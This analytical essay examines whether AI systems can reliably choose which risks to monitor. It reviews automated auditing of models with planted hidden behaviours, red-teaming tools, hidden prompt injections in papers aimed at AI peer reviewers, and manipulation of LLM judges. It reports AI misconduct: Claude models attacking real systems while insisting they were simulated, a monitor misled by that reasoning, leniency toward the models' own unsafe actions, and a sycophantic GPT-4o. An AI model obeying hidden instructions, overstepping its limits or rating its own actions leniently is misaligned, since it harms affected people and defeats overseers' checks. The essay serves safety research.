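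The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. After questioning a model at length, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An LLM classifier counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which gave every set 64 runs per behaviour and 896 overall.

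This measures recall for a single known item. Nine wrong guesses don't lower the investigator's score, so it is a poor measure of precision. Precision would be hard to measure here anyway, because Llama has some odd habits that nobody planted, and a guess that describes one of them is not exactly wrong.

With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, but rarely the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that ordinary prompts often fail to bring out this kind of behaviour, and an agent cannot identify what it never observes. Similarly, an agent testing the complaints chatbot will never see the smaller refunds for customers who write in poor English if it writes every test complaint in fluent English.

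One way to find the favouritism was to make the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

This technique worked when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and tried them all. Three tools that did this raised overall success to between 52% and 58%. When the investigator had the same techniques but had to come up with the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where one of the techniques was available, the investigator never used it. A separate step that generates varied prompts seems to help more than giving the investigator extra options. But on the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1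 percentage points.

### Failing to look and failing to recognise

An agent can miss a problem because it never looks in the right place, or because it looks and does not recognise what it sees:

*P*(find) = *P*(look) × *P*(recognise | look)

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes two reviews by GPT-5.6-terra of software in which researchers had planted defects. In a security audit, the agent opened 75 of 100 files. It read in full all four files that contained planted defects, but reported only two of the defects. In a check before a software release, it opened 136 of 221 files, and one of the 85 it skipped contained a planted defect.

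After the security audit, the agent told the user what it had covered but did not mention the 25 files it had never opened. These cases illustrate the failure but do not show how common it is. In a software review, a log of opened files can at least reveal the gap, but a list of risks comes with no record of the categories the AI never considered.

### How a starting list can narrow the search

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used tool for automated red-teaming. People write seed instructions, which are short plain-language descriptions of a scenario or behaviour to test. For each seed, an auditor model converses with the target model, playing the users and simulating any tools. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The auditor has a lot of freedom in how it carries out a seed,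 but people have already chosen the subject.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether Petri's findings would help their investigator. They ran Petri on every model with 106 of its default seeds and kept the 50 transcripts per model that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre. They gave the investigator these transcripts in addition to ordinary chat. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, about 41 fewer successes in 896 runs.

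The change varied widely between planted behaviours. The investigator found one behaviour, deferring to users even when they were wrong, in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's transcripts. Detection of another, withholding information from users who might harm animals, fell from 60 runs to 37.

Sheshadri and colleagues blame the default seeds, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and were not meant to cover every kind of problem. The investigator seems to have treated Petri's findings as a guide to what mattered. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as when it had chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model tried to preserve itself, which it almost never raised on its own.

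The narrow seeds are probably only part of the explanation. Keeping only the most concerning or bizarre transcripts may also have removed mild behaviours that the seeds did bring out. In another case, the investigator received summaries that directly described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but mistook this for sycophancy.

Petri's transcripts could still help someone who also runs the investigator without them. Suppose the runs are independent and the success rates are the same for every version of a behaviour. Two runs with chat alone would find deference to users 46% of the time, while one run with chat alone and one with the transcripts would find it 74% of the time. For the animal welfare behaviour, the mixed pair would do slightly worse, at 97% compared with more than 99% for two runs with chat alone. An AI that decides what to monitor might similarly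 benefit from making one list before it sees any examples and another afterwards.

Background material can affect the results even when people have told the auditor exactly which behaviour to look for. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents reward hack by cheating on impossible tasks. They tried four pairings of auditor and target, and ran nearly every combination of pairing and background material 20 times. Judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10.

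Some auditors could read records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. This raised the average score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Other auditors could use a real codebase as inspiration for a realistic scenario. In two pairings, this lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. In the other two, the score was close to the minimum with or without the codebase.

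Most of the increase also occurred when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, with no records of the target's behaviour. The abstract's description of how models cheat may have given the auditor new ideas. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the task differently, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions. Even so, an automated auditor can give a low score because it had poor ideas about how to test the target, so a company that stops monitoring a risk because of such a score could be making a mistake.

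Practical obstacles can also narrow what an AI tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor for harmful compliance, its provider's safeguards blocked the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the model had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to exclude its results for that behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removed 32 of the 181 seeds in Petri's second version, some of them because they triggered content filters. That was reasonable in a study of realism, but a company that removed seeds for triggering filters would lose tests for some of the most sensitive harms.

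### How far planted problems resemble monitoring

Planted behaviours may differ from the faults that models develop by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, which may make the behaviour easier to find. But they also trained their models not to confess, which makes the behaviour harder to find than many ordinary faults. Their main results come from a single base model, so success rates for the same behaviours might differ in another model.

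Choosing what to monitor is also a different task from finding a hidden behaviour. An investigator looks for one behaviour and can question the model to gather evidence. A tool such as GAF-Guard chooses risks from a description of the deployment, and a deployment usually has several relevant risks. A risk can also be relevant even if the model behaves well in every test. For example, prompt injection belongs on the complaints chatbot's list because outsiders can send the chatbot text.

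For these reasons, the 13% and 35.5% success rates don't measure how often an AI would choose the right risks to monitor. The influence of a starting list is more likely to carry over to that choice. Scoping tools often receive worked examples, and an AI that sees an example full of transparency risks may concentrate on transparency, much as the investigator concentrated on self-preservation. Nobody has tested this directly, but a company could do so by planting known risks in a use-case description before relying on the tool.

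### Who sets the scope in current tools

People still choose the broad subject in most automated red-teaming tools. Anthropic warned that the 111 seeds in its first large test with Petri were too few to explore many edge cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, including some about collusion between AI agents. It recommends that people brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues, and then discard ideas that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative. AuditBench used the original version of Petri, so the newer seeds might mislead an investigator less.

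The default seeds matter because many audits start from them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops Petri, says in its *Inspect Petri* documentation that users can run all of the more than 170 built-in seeds, choose a subset or write their own. A user can therefore set the scope of an audit with a single option, for example by selecting only the seeds tagged "sycophancy".

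Some tools let the AI choose which situations to test, while people set the standard for what counts as a failure. Abstractive red-teaming, from Anthropic's fellows programme, searches for general categories of user request that lead a model to violate one of 12 principles written beforehand. It has found failures that few people would have thought to test for, such as sexist course names in response to innocuous requests.

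*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary et al., 2025) gives the AI a similar amount of freedom. A person supplies the target risk categories and a description of an agent's tools. For each category, an LLM works out specific harms that the agent could cause. Under "leak sensitive information", for example, it may list leaking a social security number and a password. The LLM then writes tests that try to lead the agent to each harm by different routes, such as a direct request from the user or an instruction hidden in an email. When a test fails, another model rewrites it to be more persuasive.

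This approach produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of harm as the alternatives Zhou and colleagues compared it with. The wider coverage addresses the problem of a broad category having only one detector, but the gain is entirely within the categories SIRAJ is given. If unfair discrimination is not one of them, SIRAJ has no instruction to test for it.

### Why a high attack success rate says nothing about coverage

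Zhou and colleagues also report the attack success rate, which is the share of tests that produce a harmful result. They measure it separately from coverage for good reason. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of tests aimed at risk category *i*, and let *a*ᵢ be the share of those tests that succeed. Then:

attack success rate = Σ *q*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ

A category with no tests has a *q*ᵢ of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. Suppose one tester runs 200 privacy tests on the complaints chatbot and 80 succeed, for an attack success rate of 40%. A second tester divides 200 tests equally between the five relevant risks. Sixteen of the 40 privacy tests and 20 of the 40 discrimination tests succeed, and all the other tests fail. The second tester's rate is only 18%, even though only the second tester found the discrimination.

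The same chatbot could therefore appear more or less safe depending on the mix of tests. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

An agent that adjusts its tests as it goes along can make the mix even more uneven. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system that first tests every risk category once and then concentrates on those that seem weak. For a category *r* with *n*ᵣ tests and *f*ᵣ failures so far, it draws a random number:

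θᵣ ~ Beta(*f*ᵣ + 1, *n*ᵣ − *f*ᵣ + 1)

The agent then tests the category with the highest draw. Categories with many failures tend to get high draws. A category with few tests has a wide range of possible draws, so it can still be chosen.

Suppose one category has failed six of ten tests. A second category that has passed its only test will draw the higher number about 19% of the time. If it has passed ten tests, the figure is about 0.2%. This method finds failures efficiently, but it could miss a harm with a rare trigger. Ten fluent complaints to the chatbot might reveal no discrimination, and CART would then be unlikely to try one in poor English. The system does require variety in its tests, including in language, which reduces this danger if the varied tests come before CART has largely stopped choosing the category.

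In tests on tool-using agents, CART spent the largest share of its effort on malicious tools, where it had found many failures. Zhang and colleagues state that the resulting failure rates are not estimates of how often failures would occur in use.

The rates also depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 combinations of seven test-writing models and seven judges, and measured failure rates from 8% to 77%. Tests written by GPT-5.5 produced an average failure rate of 58%, while no other model's tests averaged more than 26%. They ran each combination only once, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, a company could easily reach a different view of the same product by changing its testing model.

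### Empty cells and missing rows

CART also records coverage in a matrix, with its 12 default risk categories as rows and nine capabilities, such as factuality and consistency across languages, as columns. Each test belongs to one main cell out of 108. An empty cell means nobody has tested a particular combination, such as prompt injection in another language.

Recording gaps in testing makes them much easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues present one set of results in a table broken down by capability. The fixed benchmark prompts provided scores for all seven target models on only three of the nine capabilities, while CART's own tests covered all but one of the 63 combinations of model and capability. The table marks untested combinations with a dash, so readers can distinguish an untested capability from one with no failures. Zhang and colleagues add that even a score of zero does not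 prove that a capability is safe.

A matrix cannot show whether testing missed a risk that has no row. Of the five risks that matter for the complaints chatbot, CART's default rows include prompt injection and false statements, which it calls hallucination, but not privacy loss, unfair discrimination or abusive language. A test filed under another category might uncover one of the missing risks by accident, and users can change the rows to suit a deployment. But a company that kept the defaults could fill all 108 cells and report complete coverage. If it then added the three missing rows, the matrix would have 135 cells, and the same tests would cover 80% of them.

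## Can the choice be steered by outsiders, by the deployer or by the AI's own bias?

A risk is usually missing from a monitoring list by accident, but sometimes someone has a reason to leave it out. A supplier might prefer that nobody monitors its product for privacy leaks, and a deployer might want to launch without paying for another detector. The AI that writes the list might also be lenient with itself. The best evidence on all three comes from experiments on the grades AI systems give, the verdicts they reach and the actions they take. These experiments show which kinds of pressure AI systems give in to, but not how often they would leave a risk category off a list.

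### Instructions hidden in documents

An AI that sets the scope often reads text from outside the company. LITMUS, for example, reads whatever its web search returns. If the complaints chatbot runs on a supplier's model, the supplier's documentation may become part of the use-case description. Such text can contain instructions to the AI, and LLMs don't reliably tell those instructions apart from the content they are supposed to assess.

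In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or microscopic text, for any AI that a peer reviewer might use. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers in a public archive. In eleven, the researchers asked only for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. In four, they also told the AI not to mention negatives, and in three, they gave it a list of trivial weaknesses to report. These last seven cases come closest to steering a list of risks, because the researchers tried to control what the review left out.

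The true number is probably higher, since authors could hide instructions in the version they submit to a conference and remove them before posting the paper publicly. Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap would work just as well without favouring the author. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, also condemned the practice in a 2025 statement, comparing it to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

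A year later, ICML's organisers used the same weakness to catch reviewers who had used AI against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that they put hidden instructions in the submitted papers, which would "subtly influence" any review that an LLM wrote. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, this identified hundreds of such reviewers, and the conference rejected just under 500 papers over the violations. In each case, a document changed an AI's output and the person who submitted the review apparently didn't notice. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI without the instructions leaving a detectable trace.

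### How far manipulation shifts a verdict

The effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 LLMs review 898 machine-learning papers with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Among papers that an LLM had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the scores of about three quarters when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer, but only 9.5% when GPT-5.4 was.

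Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score for only about 10% of the papers but listed fewer weaknesses for 39%. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model can keep roughly the same overall judgement while writing a less critical review. For a risk list, this would be the more worrying pattern. But the 39% could be mostly noise, because the number of weaknesses may also change when an LLM reviews the same paper twice. Distinguishing a real effect from noise would require a second set of reviews of the unaltered papers.

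In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, an instruction to give the top score raised the score of every low-scoring paper but reduced the number of weaknesses listed for only 28% of them. This often left a perfect score next to a list of faults, which an attentive editor would question. Steering a verdict on a visible risk can leave a similar contradiction, such as a low privacy-risk rating next to a description that mentions customer records. If the instruction instead removes privacy from the list of risks, there is no rating to question.

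Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested a wider range of manipulations. Their framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 methods that someone could use to raise an LLM judge's score for their own work. The person can change only what they submit, not the judge or its instructions. To separate manipulation from real improvement, the framework calculates:

shift = 0.1 × (*s*′ − *s*) − (*q*′ − *q*)

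Here *s* and *s*′ are the judge's scores out of ten before and after the manipulation, and *q* and *q*′ are automatic measures of the text's quality from 0 to 1. A manipulation succeeds if the shift is above zero.

By this measure, the strongest method succeeded 95% of the time when judges scored machine translations. Across seven methods, the average success rate against GPT-5 was 83%, but the average shift was only 0.12, or just over one point out of ten. The success rates also overstate how often judges were fooled, because the formula counts a success when a manipulation makes the text worse and the judge keeps its original score. In such cases, the judge may not have responded to the manipulation. A one-point shift would matter mainly for risks near the cut-off for monitoring.

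How easily AI judges could be manipulated depended heavily on the prompt template, the standard instructions around the text being judged. Li, Xu and colleagues used one kind of manipulation to try to make judges prefer a bad translation to a good one. Mistral-7B failed 37.5% of the time with one common template and 96.25% with another. Llama 3.1 8B never failed with the template that was worst for Mistral-7B, but it failed 73% of the time with a third template.

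The researchers then searched for a better template and found one that cut Mistral-7B's failure rate from 96.25% to 14.2%. But on OpenChat 3.5, the model they had used for the search, the average failure rate across three manipulations rose from 2.1% with the starting template to 6.1% with the new one. A template that protects one model may therefore not protect another, so a company should test again when it changes the model or the template.

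Judges were fooled in about 70% of comparisons between text summaries, but in only 28% to 31% of those that tested logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. Whether a risk is relevant to a deployment is often a matter of judgement, so scoping may be more like comparing summaries.

The defences that reduced manipulation also interfered with the assessment of honest work. On translations, manipulations succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Breaking the text into unusual fragments before the judge read it reduced this to 17%, but badly disrupted the scoring of honest work. Using a second LLM to screen submissions reduced it to 27%, but the screener accepted only two thirds of the honest ones. Warning the judge about manipulation, or marking where the submitted text began and ended, barely affected honest scores but did not reduce the success rate. Most of the models in these tests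 are small or old, and GPT-5.4's results as a paper reviewer suggest that newer models can resist the cruder methods much better.

### Descriptions that mislead without an attack

Outsiders can manipulate an AI without giving it instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a shift from hidden commands towards ordinary-looking changes. Rewording an abstract without changing its meaning has raised AI reviewers' scores. In the BadScientist study, AI reviewers favourably assessed AI-written papers based on no real experiments. The reviewers saw only the papers, so they could not check whether anyone had done the work.

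A company's description of its product can mislead an AI that sets the scope of monitoring. Suppose the description of the complaints chatbot says that an employee approves every reply, or that the chatbot handles no personal data. Either statement would lower the priority of several risks, and the Usage Governance Advisor is designed to take such answers into account. The AI is right to rely on the statement if it is true, but it will draw the same conclusion if the statement is false, and its list of risks will look just as well reasoned.

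A company could do this deliberately to avoid the cost of monitoring, but it could also happen innocently. An employee might write the description before engineers connect the chatbot to the customer database. Staff might approve every reply in the first month and stop when the number of complaints rises. The form might also have no question about who the customers are.

Defences against hidden instructions don't help here, because the description contains nothing suspicious. Checking who wrote it doesn't help either. As Li, Xu and colleagues point out, a digital signature can prove that a submission came from an authorised person but not that its content is honest.

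The format of the AI's answer affects whether anyone can find the mistake. If the AI lists privacy with a low rating and the reason "no personal data", an engineer who knows about the customer database can correct the mistake. A list of only the risks that the AI selected omits both privacy and the mistaken reason for excluding it.

### When the evidence contradicts the description

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives some reason to doubt that an AI would notice when a description is false. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models were not choosing what to monitor, but the incidents show how models can treat evidence that contradicts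 what they have been told.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while maintaining that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The model identified 79% of the outputs as real, whereas its reasoning during the incident had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Part of this gap arises because the model's original reasoning often didn't address whether an output was real. But during the incident it had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

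Stronger evidence that the system was real changed the model's statements more than its actions. At one key point, adding such evidence raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

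The false description was only part of the cause. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In simulations modelled on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models.

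The monitoring results are more relevant to the scoping step. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an LLM that reviews records of a model's actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. With the reasoning available, it judged the activity harmless because of the claims about a simulation. The false premise had therefore spread from the instructions to the model's reasoning and then to the monitor's verdict.

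A scoping AI has less chance of correcting a false premise than Claude Mythos 5 had. Claude Mythos 5 had hours of evidence that it was on the real internet, while a scoping AI may have no information about a chatbot beyond a short description.

For its first report, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for test runs that might have had internet access. The search missed some of them, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only later, while collecting records for an outside evaluator. Investigators can reread a record that an AI wrongly judged harmless, but they had no reason to look at the records the search never returned.

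### Arguing a risk off the list

A deployer can also dispute the AI's list after seeing it. *Jagged Judges*, the Meta study of frontier models, tested how LLM judges respond when their verdicts are challenged. Some challenges followed a script, such as expressing mild doubt or claiming that other reviewers disagreed, and continued for up to ten rounds. Judges changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts in response to these scripted challenges, and between 62% and 91% when another LLM adapted its arguments to their replies.

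When cases from one of the datasets were sampled without selecting for uncertainty, the rates for scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the rate for adaptive challenges was almost the same.

Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct answer, and under adaptive challenges 70% did. This suggests that a judge's willingness to drop a risk after an argument is poor evidence that the risk was irrelevant. The challenges may not have specifically favoured wrong answers, because if a judge is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and changes its mind at random, 60% of its changes will also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

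With yes-or-no verdicts, more changes went towards the stricter answer, such as "unsafe", while on a five-point scale more went towards the lenient one. A tool that rates risks from low to high might therefore be easier to sway towards leniency than one that only includes or excludes them, although the researchers can't say for certain what caused the difference.

A deployer who uses GAF-Guard may be able to remove a risk they dispute from the AI's list without persuading the AI. If they change an answer in the questionnaire, the risk agent runs again, and the new list may omit that risk. A saved conversation or an earlier version of the list would show what happened, but someone who sees only the final list would not know that the AI had ever included the risk.

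### Whether models go easy on themselves

Several studies have found that LLM judges favour their own work, a tendency that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a broader version in word-association tasks, in which models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The paper raises the question of whether this could bias a model towards its own operation, but associating words is a very different task from assessing risks.

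A model's preference for its own work is also hard to interpret, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly either because they are better or because their style is familiar. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the work the same and changing only how it appeared in the conversation. The model rated an action either after the user presented it in a new conversation or after it appeared as something the model itself had just done. The study tested ten models on code and on tasks such as handling email.

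The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that contained a security flaw. The bias also made the ratings less informative. When GPT-5 rated its code in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a working piece above a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the code appeared as its own earlier message and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

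Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to the bias. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code, even if the conversation presented the code as the judging model's own work. A company that tests its monitor on a stored set of examples could therefore miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues point out that moving the action to a new conversation largely avoids the bias.

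Anthropic found a related effect in Claude Mythos 5. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three steps since the reminder. In both studies, what a model had already done seemed to influence how it judged what came next.

In the scoping step, the bias should matter most when the AI does the work and checks it in the same conversation. An employee might ask an AI to design the complaints chatbot and then ask it which risks to monitor, or ask it whether the list it has just written is complete. GAF-Guard's separate agents may be less exposed, even if they all use the same model. But these experiments measured ratings of actions and code, and a model that rates its own work leniently won't necessarily leave risks off a list.

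### Narrowing the list on purpose

A model might also recognise a risk in its own behaviour and leave it off the list to avoid being monitored for it, though none of these experiments provides direct evidence of this. Khullar and colleagues consider the models they tested very unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of their own. They argue that a model's leniency towards its own actions can look like collusion between an AI and its monitor even without scheming. Such leniency is therefore not proof of scheming, and it could still be present if scheming were ruled out.

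Anthropic likewise found no evidence in the four incidents that the models had tried to evade oversight. This is only weak evidence about scoping, because the models had no say in what anyone monitored. One result points slightly the other way. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people, but says the effect is not large. A model could also be more candid about its doubts in private without planning to avoid monitoring.

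Deliberate narrowing would be hard to detect from the list alone. Khullar and colleagues could measure leniency by comparing risk ratings. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. If the model had instead left data leaks off a list of risks to monitor, there would have been no ratings to compare, and the list would have looked the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

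## Would people choose better, or catch what the AI left out?

A company that doesn't trust an AI to choose which risks to monitor can have people write the list or approve the AI's. Either way, someone has to notice what is missing. In the 1970s, psychologists studied how well people do this, using diagrams of reasons a car won't start.

### Missing branches on a fault tree

A fault tree sorts the ways a system could fail into branches, much as a taxonomy sorts risks into categories. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiments.

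One group of students saw a tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree. All three groups read in their instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

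Students with the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39% of failures, and other problems for 7.8%. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. Fischhoff and his colleagues later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. These are the results for everyone who saw a shortened tree:

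| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of risks could similarly make the complaints chatbot look safer than it is and lead the company to spend too much on the listed risks.

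Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people, but the mechanics may have done somewhat better than that. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. The mechanics' two groups had only 13 and 16 members, so the difference could be chance.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. People may find it hard to think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count an ignition fault as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. A company could reduce ambiguity with clearer definitions and misplaced trust with a frank warning about the AI's record, but neither would help a reviewer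 who cannot think of the missing risk.

The task differs from reviewing a list of AI risks because the students only had to estimate how much was missing, not name it. Someone who has to name missing causes may think harder about them.

### What people leave out of their own lists

People who list risks from memory are likely to favour the ones that come to mind most easily. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death. They judged accidents to be about as deadly as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many people. They also judged homicide to be about as common as fatal strokes, although strokes killed 11 times as many.

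Two American newspapers had a similar bias, with about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. People's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. The coverage may have influenced readers' views, or it may have reflected what readers were already interested in.

An employee who lists the complaints chatbot's risks from memory may also remember the ones that make the news. LLMs learn from news coverage too, so people and AI systems could overlook some of the same little-discussed risks.

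A company can also know about a risk and still fail to test for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the problem before launch.

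OpenAI had tested the update's mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No deployment test tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Those staff would almost certainly have called sycophancy a risk if asked, yet it was missing from the tests. Similarly, the language models were better at judging single words than at listing them.

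The formal tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' unease is a point in favour of human review, because people can report that something seems wrong before they have a category for it. But reviewers' doubts are useful only if the company is willing to delay a launch because of them. OpenAI has since promised to do so, even when its other measurements look good.

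This is one incident, described by the company responsible, so it doesn't show how often people omit important risks. It also includes no comparison with an AI. An LLM asked to list a chatbot's risks might well have included sycophancy, because researchers had already written a good deal about it by 2025.

### Approving a list that an AI has written

Suppose an employee receives the AI's list of four risks for the complaints chatbot, with the question "Is anything wrong here?" They can answer correctly by striking out copyright infringement, without thinking of unfair discrimination.

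Asking "What is missing?" would prompt people to search for other risks, but the fault-tree results suggest that it may not help much. The participants knew that their tree was probably incomplete and had a line for whatever it left out, but they still underestimated how much was missing.

Showing reviewers the full taxonomy along with the AI's selection should help more, because they can then check each category the AI left out. Reviewers who see only the selection are in much the same position as the students with the shortened tree.

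*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Amazon Web Services that does prompt reviewers for missing threats. The tool reads a program's source code and uses several AI agents to list threats and work out how an attacker might carry out each one. It pauses at three points so that security experts can correct its work. When they review the list of threats, they answer questions about whether the threats make sense, whether their priorities are right, which are false positives, and which threats are missing. If they type in a missing threat, the agent that wrote the list runs again with their comments.

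Three of those four questions are about threats already on the list. The published scores measure the quality of the tool's output, not how many threats the experts add, so they cannot show whether the fourth question works.

The tool also produced exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications in the evaluation, which ranged from car manufacturing to travel booking. It is very unlikely that all seven had the same number of relevant threats, so the number probably reflects the instructions or the model's tendencies. An expert can't tell from a list of 12 whether it should have included 20.

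Two well-known biases could make approval less effective. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to what you saw first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. The fault-tree experiments are evidence of something like anchoring, but they don't test automation bias, because the students had no reason to think a computer had drawn the tree. People might trust an AI's list more than a researcher's diagram because it reads fluently and gives reasons, or they might trust it less because they have seen AI systems make mistakes.

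A reviewer can avoid much of the anchoring by listing the risks before seeing the AI's list. The employee might write down privacy loss, unfair discrimination and rude replies. The AI's list leaves out discrimination, so somebody has to decide whether to include it. Nobody would have raised that question in the ordinary approval process. The reviewer has to write their list first because it would no longer be independent once they had read the AI's.

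Writing the list first takes longer, and a tired employee may write a poor one. This approach also misses risks that neither the person nor the AI thinks of.

### Adding a second AI

A company could save the employee's time by asking a second AI to look for omissions. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems tend to miss the same risks. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because their electrical cables ran too close together.

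Suppose the company merges the lists from two reviewers. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the chances that the first and second reviewers miss a relevant risk, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

*P*(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If a deployment has ten relevant risks and an AI misses each one 20% of the time, it will leave out two on average. Adding the list of a second, equally good AI whose misses are independent of the first's (ρ = 0) would reduce this to 0.4, because both would miss a given risk 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss a given risk 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the combined list would leave out 1.2 risks on average. The second AI would then recover an average of 0.8 risks, half of the 1.6 it would recover if its misses were independent.

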